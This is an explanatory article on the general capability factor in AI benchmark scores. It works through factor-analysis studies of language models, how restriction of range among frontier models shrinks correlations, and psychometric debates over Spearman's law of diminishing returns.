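# Restriction of range and the general capability factor among frontier AI models

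## What a general capability factor is and how it was found

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers and outside testers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that yield a score. Some benchmarks consist of exam questions in science or law, and others require the model to write working code. In agentic benchmarks, the model uses tools to complete a task over many steps, for instance by typing commands into a computer. Public tables list the scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. A model that scores well on one benchmark tends to score well on the others, even when the benchmarks seem to have little in common.

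A general capability factor, or general factor for short, is a single unobserved quantity that accounts for this shared part of the scores. Psychologists developed the mathematics early in the twentieth century to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The researchers who brought it to AI kept most of the vocabulary. The factor is a statistical summary and not by itself a cause. Greater size, better training data or a later release date could each produce the same pattern of scores.

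### A small invented example

Suppose five models take three benchmarks, with these scores out of 100:

| Model | Science questions | Programming | Command-line tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| E | 70 | 50 | 40 |

Correlation measures how closely two columns move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The models' distances from the column average are −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 for science, and −20, 0, −10, 20 and 10 for programming. Multiplying each model's two distances and adding the products gives 800. Dividing by 1,000, the largest sum possible for columns with this much spread, gives a correlation of 0.8. Science and command-line tasks also correlate at 0.8, and programming and command-line tasks at 0.7. All three correlations are positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold.

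The one-factor model is the simplest explanation of such a pattern. The analyst first standardizes each column, subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), and then supposes that for every model and every benchmark

score = loading × general factor + specific part.

Each model has a single value of the general factor, which is the same for every benchmark. Each benchmark has a loading, which measures how strongly its scores depend on the factor. The rest of a model's score on a benchmark is the specific part, which combines the model's particular ability on that benchmark with measurement error. If the specific parts are uncorrelated with the factor and with one another, the correlation between two benchmarks comes only from the factor and equals the product of their loadings.

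In the example, the science and programming loadings must multiply to 0.8, the science and command-line loadings to 0.8, and the programming and command-line loadings to 0.7. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of the science loading, which is 0.64 / 0.7, or 0.91. The science loading is therefore 0.96, and the other two are 0.84 each. With a single factor, a standardized loading is also the correlation between the benchmark and the factor, and its square is the share of the benchmark's variance (the square of its standard deviation) that the factor explains. The factor explains 91% of the variance in science, 70% in programming and 70% in command-line tasks, or 77% on average.

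Three loadings can always reproduce three positive correlations this similar in size, so the perfect fit is not evidence for a general factor. With twelve benchmarks, a one-factor model has only 12 loadings to reproduce 66 correlations, so it can fail to fit.

Many studies use principal components instead of factors. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most total variance, including variance specific to single benchmarks. Factor analysis models only the variance that the benchmarks share. The first-component share, the percentage of all variance that the first principal component captures, is therefore a little higher than the share of a general factor. In the invented table, the first component captures 84% of the variance and the general factor 77%.

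An analyst must still decide how many factors or components to keep. Each has an eigenvalue, which expresses its size in units of one benchmark's variance. In the example, the three components have eigenvalues of 2.53, 0.30 and 0.17, which add up to three. Under an old rule of thumb, the Kaiser rule, the analyst keeps those with eigenvalues above 1. But the eigenvalues of a table always average 1, so even a table of random numbers has some above it. To correct for this, the analyst can use parallel analysis, which involves generating many random tables with as many rows and columns as the real one and keeping only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than those from the random tables. Chance has a large effect in small tables. With five models, the correlation between two columns of random numbers has a standard deviation of 0.5.

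### From three factors to one

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) say in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* that they were the first to apply this method to language models. They used 27 tasks from HELM, a suite of tests, and 29 models released between 2020 and early 2023. The models ranged from 410 million to 530 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Most pairs of tasks correlated positively, but some did not, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews and answering law-school admission questions, which correlated at −0.25.

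The analysis found three factors, which the team named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. They explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, respectively. The model fit the data poorly. Two common fit indices, CFI and TLI, approach 1 when a model reproduces the correlations well, and psychometricians usually want at least 0.90 or 0.95. Here they were 0.70 and 0.61. A third index, RMSEA, should be near zero, with a usual maximum of 0.08, but was 0.26. The team expected a poor fit from such a small sample and ran a Bayesian analysis as a check, which also found three factors.

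The factor scores suggest further caution. On reasoning, two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.6 and 3.1, the next model scored 1.0, and most of the others clustered below zero, so two models from one family strongly influenced that factor. The language-modelling factor rests largely on tests of raw next-word prediction. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, correlated with lower scores on that factor (−0.50) and higher scores on reasoning (0.44). The split between the two factors therefore partly reflects whether developers chose to instruction-tune their models.

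The three factors did not rule out a general one either, because they correlated with each other: comprehension with reasoning at 0.51, comprehension with language modelling at 0.43, and language modelling with reasoning at 0.22. Applying the arithmetic from the invented table to these correlations gives a factor above the three, on which comprehension loads at almost exactly 1. With 29 models, this result is too uncertain to rely on (the interval around 0.22 includes zero), but it shows how a study can report three abilities and still be compatible with one dominant dimension.

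That dimension showed clearly in a much larger sample. For *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023; journal version 2024), Ilić and Gignac downloaded the scores of 3,862 models in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Removing near-copies left 591. Among the models of known size, half had fewer than about 7 billion parameters, and a few had more than 80 billion. Scores also varied widely, with a mean of 18% and a standard deviation of 21 points on a test of grade-school arithmetic. All 66 correlations among the 12 tests were positive, and their mean was 0.73, compared with the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of human test batteries.

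In Ilić and Gignac's final model, a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in human samples, and had an average loading of 0.81. The model also had one narrower factor for knowledge and reading tests. The general factor may be this strong partly because of the choice of tests. Nine of the twelve came from a single collection of exam questions, MMLU, and the three composites of general and professional knowledge correlated with each other at 0.98 or more, which makes them close to one test entered three times. Ilić and Gignac concede that the narrow set of tests may have inflated the 66% figure. They also point out that computer tests with hundreds of questions have little of the measurement error that weakens correlations.

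They also found that the factor had a correlation of 0.54 with parameter count. It rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off between 10 and 20 billion, and rose more gently past 30 billion. Kearns (2026) considers this the central weakness of the whole approach in his Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. He argues that human populations have nothing like the laws that tie a model's performance to its scale, and that an analysis that leaves out scale produces a "capability" factor that mostly stands in for parameter count. Still, a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variance in the factor linearly unexplained by size, so size can't be the full explanation, at least in that sample.

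The factor appeared again in 2026, with different models and benchmarks. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, using results from Artificial Analysis, a company whose public leaderboard includes both small open models and the leading commercial ones. Parallel analysis retained one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had the highest loading, at 0.94, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, had the lowest, at 0.77. Two of the benchmarks were agentic. Terminal-Bench, where the model works at a command line, loaded at 0.83, and τ-Bench, where it talks to a simulated customer, loaded at 0.82. Squaring these loadings shows that the factor leaves roughly 30% and 33% of the variance in the two agentic benchmarks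 unexplained.

The factor is general only across the benchmarks in the table. The same team built an image version of a classic matrix-reasoning puzzle, and models' scores on it barely correlated (0.09) with their averages on standard benchmarks. The team ran only ten models on its new tests, so this result is weak evidence at most.

### Why the count of factors varies

The exception is Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), who found eight factors in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. They tested 60 models from 24 families on 44 tasks. The open models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, a far narrower range than in the HELM sample. They labelled the factors as skills, including long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge, and social and ethical judgment.

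| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Rule for the number of factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29, from 0.41 to 530 billion parameters | 27 | Hull method (balances fit against simplicity) | 3 factors, 82% of variance together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591, typically about 7 billion parameters | 12 | parallel analysis, then model fit | 1 general factor with 66%, 1 narrower factor |
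| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 from a public leaderboard | 10 | parallel analysis | 1 factor, 75% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60, open ones from 2 to 27 billion parameters | 44 | Kaiser rule and 85% of cumulative variance | 8 factors |

The fourth column explains a good part of the last. With a threshold of 85%, Haznitrama and colleagues would have had to keep more than one factor, since their first explains only 75% of the variance. The Kaiser rule keeps factors even more readily when a table has many columns. For pure noise with 60 rows and 44 columns, random matrix theory gives a largest eigenvalue a little above 3 and more than a dozen eigenvalues above 1. Parallel analysis would therefore keep a first factor only if its eigenvalue exceeded about 3, while the Kaiser rule requires only that it exceed 1. Maimon and colleagues did compare against random data in a separate analysis of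 models that turn text into numerical codes. The sixth and last factor passed, but its loadings were so weak and scattered that they could not interpret it.

Parallel analysis can also pick the wrong number of factors. Ilić and Gignac cite simulation work in which it does so about a quarter of the time. In their own data it supported keeping one factor, but a one-factor model fitted badly (a TLI of 0.81), and so did a two-factor model (0.87). They got a good fit only after adding the knowledge-and-reading factor and allowing an extra link within each of three pairs of similar tests.

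The choice of rotation matters as much as the retention rule. Once an analysis has several factors, the analyst can rotate them, which redraws the axes without changing how well the model fits. Maimon and colleagues follow the convention of keeping factors uncorrelated, so a general factor cannot appear as a correlation between skills, and whatever all the tasks share is divided among their eight factors. Their solution is stable in that dropping 30% of the models turned the factors by less than 14 degrees, but they do not claim to have found the "correct" number of skills. So eight skills and one strong general factor may well describe the same kind of score table. The leading factor's share of the variance and whether every benchmark loads on it deserve more trust than the number of factors, and the two largest samples agree on both.

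One of their checks bears on newer models. When they left out 20 models one at a time and rebuilt each one's scores from a dozen tasks, the average error was 0.095 on a standardized scale. When they fitted the factors to 48 earlier models and applied them to the newest, the average error rose to between 0.32 and 0.42. They interpreted this as movement within the same factor structure, concentrated in a few model families, but it could also be an early sign that the structure was shifting.

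All these samples mix very different models, and a single factor should distinguish a small early model from a flagship well. Frontier models, the most capable at a given date, are a selected few of similar scale. The question is whether the general factor still separates them, or whether their differences, above all in agentic work, come from independent specializations, meaning strengths and weaknesses on groups of benchmarks that a model's general level does not predict. The factor may be just as real among frontier models but vary too little to show, because a narrow range of ability shrinks correlations by itself. Alternatively, abilities that rise together in weaker models may no longer do so in the strongest. The available measurements, on a few closely matched models, may also be too coarse to tell.

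## How a narrow range of ability shrinks correlations

Height and weight correlate strongly among a mix of babies, children and adults. The correlation is usually lower among teenagers, and lower still among boys of exactly the same age. *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability* (Thomson, 1951) gives this example because the same effect occurs in mental testing. Taller boys still tend to be heavier, but when the boys differ little in height, most of the differences in their weight come from other causes, such as build and diet, so the correlation falls.

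Psychologists call this restriction of range. A graduate school that admits mainly applicants with high scores on the GRE, an American admissions test, may find that the scores barely predict who does well later, because the lower-scoring applicants who would have shown the connection never enrolled. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017) found in simulations that such correlations depend as much on how a school selects its students as on any causal link. Counting only the students who graduated has a similar effect, because it selects on the outcome. Both kinds of selection probably affect frontier models, since analysts pick the models with strong scores and developers are likely to shelve some weak ones before outsiders can test them.

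### The range-ratio formula

The one-factor model predicts the size of the effect. If every benchmark has the same loading λ in a wide sample, the general factor accounts for λ² of the variance in each standardized score, and the specific part accounts for the remaining 1 − λ². Any two benchmarks then correlate at r = λ².

Now take a narrower sample in which the factor's standard deviation is u times its former size, and let everything else stay as it was. The number u is the range ratio. The factor now contributes u²λ² to the variance of each score, while the specific part still contributes 1 − λ². The new correlation r' is the factor's contribution divided by the total:

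r' = u²r / (u²r + 1 − r)

Dividing the factor's contribution by the specific part's gives a simpler form:

r' / (1 − r') = u² × r / (1 − r)

Suppose ten benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.80 in the wide sample. Then r / (1 − r) is 4, so the factor contributes four times as much variance as the specific part. If u is 0.5, this ratio falls to 4 × 0.25 = 1, and r' is 0.50. If u is 0.3, the ratio falls to 0.36, and r' is 0.26.

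The first component's share of the variance also falls. When every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, that share is (1 + (K − 1)r) / K. With ten benchmarks, it is 82% in the wide sample, 55% when u is 0.5 and 34% when u is 0.3.

Stricter selection produces a smaller range ratio. Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, list the standard deviation that remains after selecting the top part of a bell curve: 0.60 of the original for the top half, 0.41 for the top tenth and 0.37 for the top twentieth. A range ratio of 0.3 corresponds to roughly the top 1%. The table applies the formula to these figures for ten benchmarks that correlate at 0.80 in the full population, assuming that the analyst selects on the general factor itself.

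| Models kept | Range ratio u | Correlation between benchmarks | Standardized loading | First-component share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 82% |
| Top half | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 63% |
| Top tenth | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 46% |
| Top twentieth | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 42% |
| About the top 1% | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 34% |

The eight best models on a leaderboard of 156 are about the top 5%, so range ratios between 0.3 and 0.4 are realistic if model abilities follow a bell curve. But abilities may have a long upper tail instead. In Burnell and colleagues' sample, for example, two models stood far above the rest on the reasoning factor. With a tail like that, the top models differ more from one another than a bell curve implies, so correlations shrink less.

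Suppose that scores on one benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points in the wide sample, with r still at 0.80. The factor then accounts for a standard deviation of 17.9 points and the specific part for 8.9. (Variances add, but standard deviations do not.) In a sample with u = 0.3, the factor's part shrinks to 5.4 points and the specific part stays at 8.9. Scoring nine points above what a model's general level predicts is therefore minor in the wide sample, but among the leaders it matters more than a typical difference in general ability.

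When two benchmarks have equal loadings, the factor adds the same amount to a model's score on each and cancels out of the gap between them. The standard deviation of the gap is therefore 12.6 points in both samples, even though the correlation has dropped from 0.80 to 0.26. Thomson pointed out that the variance of such differences hardly depends on selection, provided that selection has narrowed both tests about equally. In his example, it is 681 in the population and 625 in a selected sample. Two leading models can therefore look like specialists even though their profiles differ no more than those of two randomly chosen models.

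With unequal loadings, the formula applies to each benchmark separately, with the squared loading in place of r. If the standard deviation of the general factor among the leaders were only 0.3 times that among all 156 models studied by Haznitrama and colleagues, the loading of GPQA Diamond would fall from 0.94 to 0.64, that of Terminal-Bench from 0.83 to 0.41 and that of τ-Bench from 0.82 to 0.39. The expected correlation between the two agentic benchmarks would fall from 0.68 to 0.16. The factor would explain about 17% of the variance in Terminal-Bench, compared with 69% before, but still 41% of the variance in GPQA Diamond. An analyst who looked only at the leaders might well conclude that agentic skill had separated from general ability, although the calculation changes only the spread of the general factor.

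### What selection leaves alone

In the points example, an increase of one wide-sample standard deviation in general ability raises the benchmark score by 17.9 points, both in the wide sample and among the leaders. This is the raw loading, the effect of the factor in the units of the test. The standardized loading falls from 0.89 to 0.51 only because the analyst divides by the spread of the scores, and among the leaders most of that spread comes from the specific part.

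Karl Pearson published formulas for the effect of selection on correlations at the start of the twentieth century, and D. N. Lawley later extended them to any number of variables. Thomson applied them to a one-factor example in which four tests have loadings of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. Selecting people on the first test until its standard deviation is 0.6 of its original value lowers the loadings to 0.78, 0.68, 0.56 and 0.46, and a single factor still accounts for every correlation. A researcher with only the selected sample would see a somewhat weak one-factor structure and no sign of selection.

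The range-ratio formula reproduces these figures for the three tests not used in selection. Selecting on the first test reduces the general factor's standard deviation to 0.69 of its former value, and with u = 0.69 the formula gives 0.68, 0.56 and 0.46 for those three. For the first test it gives 0.82, which is too high because selection also made that test's specific part correlate at −0.39 with the general factor. People can meet the cutoff through general ability or a particular knack for the test, so among those selected, people with less of one tend to have more of the other.

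Two papers by the psychometrician William Meredith set out when raw loadings survive selection. Meredith (1964), in *Notes on Factorial Invariance*, used Lawley's theorem to show that the same raw loadings hold in every subgroup that selection can produce, on two conditions. The selection must not act directly on the observed scores, and it must not remove a factor's variation altogether. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gave the case in which the specific variances stay the same as well, so that the covariances in the selected group are

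Σₛ = ΛΦₛΛ′ + Ψ

Here Λ holds the raw loadings, Φₛ the variances and covariances of the factors in the selected group, and Ψ the specific variances. Only Φₛ differs from its value in the wide population. Meredith called this strict factorial invariance. It requires that selection into the sample be unrelated to the specific parts, which rules out selection on any function of the scores themselves.

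Choosing models by size or release date could meet this requirement if size and date affect the scores only through the general factor. That is uncertain for agentic work. If developers gave all the newest models extra training in tool use, a sample of new models would have higher agentic scores than its general level predicts, so selecting by date would also have affected the specific parts of the scores.

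If analysts keep the scores in their original units, they can use invariance to check whether restriction of range alone could explain a drop in loadings. Most software sets the factor's standard deviation to 1 in whatever sample it receives. If the standard deviation has narrowed from 1 to 0.3, every raw loading shrinks to 0.3 of its wide-sample value. Loadings of 17.9 and 12 points become 5.4 and 3.6, and their ratio stays at about 1.5. Restriction of range alone cannot make the agentic loadings fall by a larger proportion than the others. If they do, the cause may be a real change of structure or a ceiling on the scores. Most studies standardize each column within the small sample, which makes this comparison impossible.

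### Selecting on a single benchmark

Psychologists often know the exact test that an institution used for selection, and they have a formula for working back to the correlation in the full population. Most call it Thorndike's Case II. The psych R package's *rangeCorrection* function, part of a widely used statistics library, applies it by default. If r is the correlation in the selected group, R the correlation in the population, and U the population's standard deviation on the selection test divided by the selected group's (so U = 1/u), then

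R = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Suppose that two benchmarks correlate at 0.80 in the population, and that selecting on one of them cuts its standard deviation to 0.3 of the original. The formula, run backwards, gives a correlation of 0.37 in the selected group, whereas the range-ratio formula gave 0.26 for the same two numbers. The results differ because a benchmark measures the factor imperfectly, so cutting the benchmark's spread to 0.3 of the original cuts the factor's spread only to 0.52. The 0.52 comes from the standard formula for how selecting on one variable changes the spread of another, which *Indirect Selection* sets out.

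Benchmarks that played no part in this selection would still correlate with one another at 0.52. The benchmark used to decide which models counted as frontier would correlate with them at only 0.37, so the test that observers trust most can look the least related to the others. Dunbar and Linn show the same effect with two tests that correlate with later performance at 0.50 and 0.45. When only the top 30% on the stronger predictor remain, its correlation falls to 0.29, below the other test's 0.33. Selection can even change the sign of a weak correlation. In Thomson's invented figures for eleven-year-olds in Massachusetts, arithmetic and drawing correlate at 0.06, but at about −0.11 among children whose intelligence-test scores vary less.

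Nobody chooses frontier models on one benchmark alone, and Le and Schmidt (2006), in *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, say that selection on a single measured test is rare among people too. Selection usually acts on something related to the test, such as an unrecorded mixture of scores and judgments. Applying Thorndike's formula in these cases typically leaves the corrected correlation much too low, because the spread of the underlying ability always shrinks more than the spread of the observed score unless the test is perfectly reliable.

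The earlier example shows how serious the error can be. When the factor narrows to 0.3, the standard deviation of each benchmark falls only to 0.52 of its former value, since the specific part stays the same. An analyst who sees a correlation of 0.26 and a spread ratio of 0.52 and applies Thorndike's formula will get 0.47. The true value is 0.80. A formula in Thomson's book, named after Otis and Kelley, suits this case better. It applies when selection has narrowed both tests equally:

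(1 − R) / (1 − r) = (spread ratio of the tests)²

With these numbers, 1 − R is 0.272 × 0.735, or 0.20, so R is 0.80. The analyst needs only the standard deviations in the two samples and the correlation in the narrow one.

Every such correction rests on assumptions about the population, and Dunbar and Linn name two for the Pearson–Lawley family, which includes Thorndike's formula. The average score on one test must rise in a straight line with the score on the other (linearity), and people's scores must scatter equally widely around that line at every level (constant scatter). Both assumptions are doubtful for AI models. Benchmark scores cannot go below 0 or above 100, so the relation between two benchmarks bends near the ends of the scale, and the scatter narrows there. Scores on easy benchmarks level off among the best models, while on very hard benchmarks weak models all score near zero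 and only the strongest begin to separate.

Violating these assumptions can make the corrected correlation too low or too high. Dunbar and Linn report simulations that kept the top tenth of a population and applied the correction with full knowledge of the selection variable. When both assumptions held, the average error was −0.006 on Fisher's z, a stretched version of the correlation scale. The corrected values were too low by 0.12 when the line flattened at the extremes, too high by 0.04 when the scatter narrowed there, and too low by 0.09 when both happened. If the line steepens towards the top while the scatter narrows, as might happen on a very hard benchmark, the correction can make the correlation much too high.

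Correcting for restriction of range also increases sampling error. Dunbar and Linn consider a corrected correlation of 0.5 from a sample of 100, where the selected group has a third of the population's spread. Correction raises the standard error from 0.10 to 0.20. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so with 20 models the standard error would be about 0.44, which makes the corrected correlation nearly useless.

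Another objection is that researchers can apply corrections selectively. *Predictive validities* (2009), a critique of the evidence for tests such as the GRE, argues that testing organizations prefer adjustments that raise their correlations to those that lower them, and rarely test the assumptions behind them. Anyone who already believes in a general factor could do the same with frontier models, by blaming every weak correlation on a narrow range and correcting it upwards.

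Using the formula in the forward direction is safer. The analyst estimates loadings and specific variances in a large, varied sample, predicts the correlations among the leaders if only the range has changed, and compares the prediction with the data. This still depends on the formula's assumptions, but it avoids multiplying up a small, noisy correlation, and the prediction can turn out wrong. If the formula predicts 0.26 and the observed correlation is 0.25, that is not evidence of independent specializations, nor is it strong evidence against them. A correlation near zero where the formula predicts 0.5 would need an explanation other than the narrower range.

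### Selecting on a total

Public leaderboards often rank models by their average score over several benchmarks, and "frontier" may mean a high place in that ranking. Selecting models by a total score narrows the range of the general factor and also creates trade-offs between the scores that make up the total.

Suppose a list includes only models whose scores on two benchmarks add up to exactly 150. One model scores 90 and 60, another 75 and 75, and a third 60 and 90. Each point gained on one benchmark is a point lost on the other, so the correlation on the list is −1, whatever it is among models in general. Real selection is looser but works the same way. A model with a mediocre exam score stays on the list only if its other scores make up for it, and models that are mediocre at everything are excluded.

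The result for more benchmarks takes only a few lines. If the total of K scores never changes, its variance is zero. But the variance of a total is the sum of the variances of its K parts and the K(K − 1) covariances between them (counting each pair twice). If every score has the same variance v, then

0 = Kv + K(K − 1) × (average covariance)

The average covariance is therefore −v/(K − 1), and dividing by v gives an average correlation of −1/(K − 1). This is −0.5 for three benchmarks and −0.11 for ten.

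Clemans (1966), in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures*, worked out the properties of scores like these, which he called ipsative because each person's scores add up to the same total. In one of his examples, a questionnaire with six such scales called the Study of Values, 11 to 13 of the 15 correlations were negative, depending on the sample. Clemans also proved that if the original scores all correlate equally, even at zero, their ipsative versions correlate at exactly −1/(K − 1), where K is the number of scales. Ten benchmarks that correlated at 0.80 among all models would therefore have the same correlations as ten uncorrelated benchmarks once the total was fixed, and no analysis of the fixed-total scores could recover the general factor.

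Total scores still vary among the models on a real frontier list, so the effect depends on how strongly the benchmarks correlated before selection. For K equally correlated benchmarks, selecting on the total removes all correlation when the total's range ratio, v, satisfies v²(1 + (K − 1)r) = 1 − r. With ten benchmarks at r = 0.80, v must be as small as 0.16. Keeping the top twentieth by total lowers their correlation to 0.32, close to the 0.36 left by selecting on the factor itself. The trade-off therefore adds little to the ordinary shrinkage when the factor is strong and there are many benchmarks. If the ten benchmarks correlate at only 0.40, keeping the top twentieth by total leaves a correlation of about 0.01, compared with 0.08 for selection on the factor. With three benchmarks at 0.80, a range ratio of 0.3 for the total leaves a correlation of 0.05.

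Fixing the total is the most extreme form of selection, and Pearson's formula then becomes a partial correlation, the correlation between two scores with a third quantity held constant. Analysts often do something similar without discarding any models, by subtracting each model's average from its scores or removing the first principal component, then looking for specializations in what remains. Clemans worked with the first centroid, an older, hand-calculated version of the first principal component. He showed that subtracting averages from standardized scores gives the same covariances as removing an equally weighted first component, provided that each benchmark has the same total correlation with the others. The match stays close even when this condition fails. In his six-variable example, the column totals of the correlation matrix ranged from 1.78 to 3.15, yet corresponding covariances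 differed by at most 0.05.

The subtraction alone therefore makes the average correlation between residual scores negative. In a table of ten equally variable benchmarks, it produces an average of −0.11, so a residual correlation of −0.11 between programming and science questions doesn't show whether developers trade one skill for the other.

Even a large negative correlation between residuals can arise simply because each model's residuals add up to zero. Suppose that five agentic and five exam benchmarks have equally variable residuals, which correlate at 0.3 within each group. Each column of the correlation matrix must then add up to zero as well, so 1 + 4 × 0.3 + 5b = 0, where b is the correlation between benchmarks in different groups, and b is −0.44. The evidence for specialization in such a table is the positive correlation within each group. The apparent trade-off between agentic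 skill and exam skill follows from that correlation by arithmetic.

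## When the structure itself changes with ability

Restriction of range changes the sample but not the one-factor model. The model may also change with ability. Stronger test-takers may have abilities that are less closely related, so their scores would correlate weakly even in a sample with plenty of variation. Psychologists call this differentiation and have studied it in people for about a century.

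### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

In 1927 Charles Spearman, the psychologist who first proposed a general factor of intelligence, compared 22 children with intellectual disabilities and 78 children of average ability. The average correlation between tests was 0.782 among the disabled children and 0.466 among the others. As Facon (2004) recounts in *Are correlations between cognitive abilities highest in low-IQ groups during childhood?*, Spearman inferred that the general factor influences each ability less in people who have more of that factor. He linked this to the economic law of diminishing returns, under which each extra unit of an input adds less output than the last, and psychologists now call his rule by that name.

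These two correlations alone can't establish the rule. The range-ratio formula gives the same drop if every loading stays the same but the general factor varies half as much among the average children as among the disabled ones.

Detterman and Daniel revived the question in 1989. They sorted people who had taken one of two Wechsler intelligence tests into five groups by their scores on a single subtest, Information. Fogarty and Stankov (1995), in *Challenging the "Law of Diminishing Returns"*, quote the average correlations in each group:

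| Test | Lowest group | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISC-R (children) | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| WAIS-R (adults) | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Nearly two thirds of the decline occurs between the lowest group and the next, and none occurs between the top two. Fogarty and Stankov argue that the most convincing evidence for the law comes from comparing people with an IQ below about 78 with those just above them. If models followed the same pattern, the structure would change among weak models and be much the same for the leaders and the models just behind them.

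Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, pooled 408 studies from 106 articles published across a hundred years. Both correlations and loadings fell as ability rose, and the effect stayed nearly constant over that time. But Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021), in *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, count only a little over half of the individual studies as directly confirming the law.

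### Results that go the other way

Several large samples show little or no effect. *Spearman's law of diminishing returns in normative samples* (Saklofske, Yang and colleagues, 2008) found no evidence for the law in the large groups used to set the scoring scale for later Wechsler tests in the United States, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands. *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* (Arden and Plomin, 2007) followed British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The first principal component explained more variance in the lower-ability half at every age, but most of the differences were not significant.

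Facon analysed 574 French children aged 4 to 9 who had taken seven subtests. He used each subtest in turn to divide the children into a lower and a higher group, and correlated the other six within each group. When he divided them by vocabulary, the average correlation was 0.334 in the lower group and 0.258 in the higher, the largest gap of the seven. Only one of the seven comparisons was statistically significant. That comparison went slightly against the law on average, and a single outlying value caused its significance. Facon suspects differentiation may appear later in childhood. He points to American data in which the gap between people below and above an IQ of 100 was 0.06 at ages 6 to 11 and 0.25 at ages 25 to 54.

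Fogarty and Stankov attribute differences in the general factor's strength across ability levels to the difficulty of the tests. They compare the general factor to physical energy. Extra energy helps a strong person little when the weights are light. When the weights are heavy, it helps only the strong, because a weak person can't lift them. Fogarty and Stankov therefore expected hard tests to show a stronger general factor among more able people. To test this, they chose 25 high-scoring and 20 low-scoring boys from a group of 141 at an Australian school and gave them pairs of tasks to do at the same time. In one pair, the boys looked for hidden figures while listening for a changed note in a melody. Scores on the two pairs correlated at 0.44 among the high scorers and −0.02 among the low scorers, and the spread of scores was about the same in both groups.

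The samples were small, so the evidence is weak. A one-sided test of the difference just reached significance, while a comparison of the full correlation matrices did not (p = 0.16). A second study, with 28 high scorers and 29 low scorers, used four speed tests whose items are easy for everyone. The first component captured 60% of the variance in the high group and 58% in the low group. The researchers conclude that correlations are high wherever the tests separate people well. If the same holds for AI, benchmarks hard enough to spread out the leading models could show a general factor among them that easier benchmarks hide.

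Murray, Dixon and Johnson (2013), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, showed that the shape of the score distribution can produce the law by itself. In their simulations, positively skewed tests (many low scores and a long tail of high ones) produced the law, and negatively skewed tests produced its reverse. The skew did not have to be large, and real data from a study of twins broadly matched the simulations.

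This direction is surprising because easy tests, on which many people score near the maximum, usually have negative skew, yet Fogarty and Stankov expect them to produce the law. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, report a finding by Murray and colleagues that may explain the difference. In the positively skewed tests, the part of the scores that the factor does not explain grew with ability, which lowers correlations at the top. A very hard benchmark, on which most models score near zero and a few do well, has this kind of skew. It could make the leading models look like specialists even when the structure is the same at every level of ability.

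### Why splitting the sample biases the answer

Most studies of the law divide people into a lower and a higher group and compare the correlations. Sorting people by their total score on the same tests that are then correlated creates the same trade-offs between tests as selecting models by their average score. When Facon split children by one subtest at a time, the average correlation over seven splits was 0.36 in the lower groups and 0.35 in the higher ones. When he sorted the same children by total IQ, it fell to 0.18 in both.

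Splitting models at the middle of a symmetrical distribution restricts the range equally in both halves, so comparing them can still be fair. Separating a small top group from everyone else restricts the top group's range far more. Suppose again that benchmarks correlate at 0.80 among all models and that the general factor follows a bell curve. Among the top 5% of models on that factor, benchmarks correlate at 0.36. Among the other 95%, the factor keeps 90% of its original standard deviation, and benchmarks correlate at 0.76. An analyst who compared frontier models with all the rest would see what looks like strong differentiation, even though the data contain none.

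Leaving the sorting test out of the analysis, as Facon did, removes the trade-off between tests but not the narrowing.

### Telling differentiation from restriction of range

Psychologists have developed better tests, which look for something that restriction of range leaves alone.

| Test | Prediction if only the range has narrowed | Prediction under differentiation |
|---|---|---|
| Compare raw loadings and specific variances between groups | Both stay the same, and only the factor's variance is smaller among the leaders | Some raw loadings are smaller among the leaders, or specific variances are larger |
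| Fit a loading that changes with the factor | The loading is the same at every level | The loading falls as the factor rises |
| Split on an outside variable and compare groups with equal spread | Correlations are equal | Correlations are lower in the stronger group |

To test whether the raw loadings differ, the researcher fits the one-factor model to both groups at once, first letting the loadings vary between groups and then forcing them to be equal. If the fit becomes much worse, the loadings differ. This is a test of measurement invariance, the condition that Meredith's theorems describe. The factor has no natural unit, so the researcher must fix one benchmark's loading at the same value in both groups.

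The test can detect differentiation only when it affects some benchmarks more than others. If differentiation shrank every raw loading to 0.3 of its former value, the covariances would be the same as if the factor's standard deviation had shrunk by that proportion instead.

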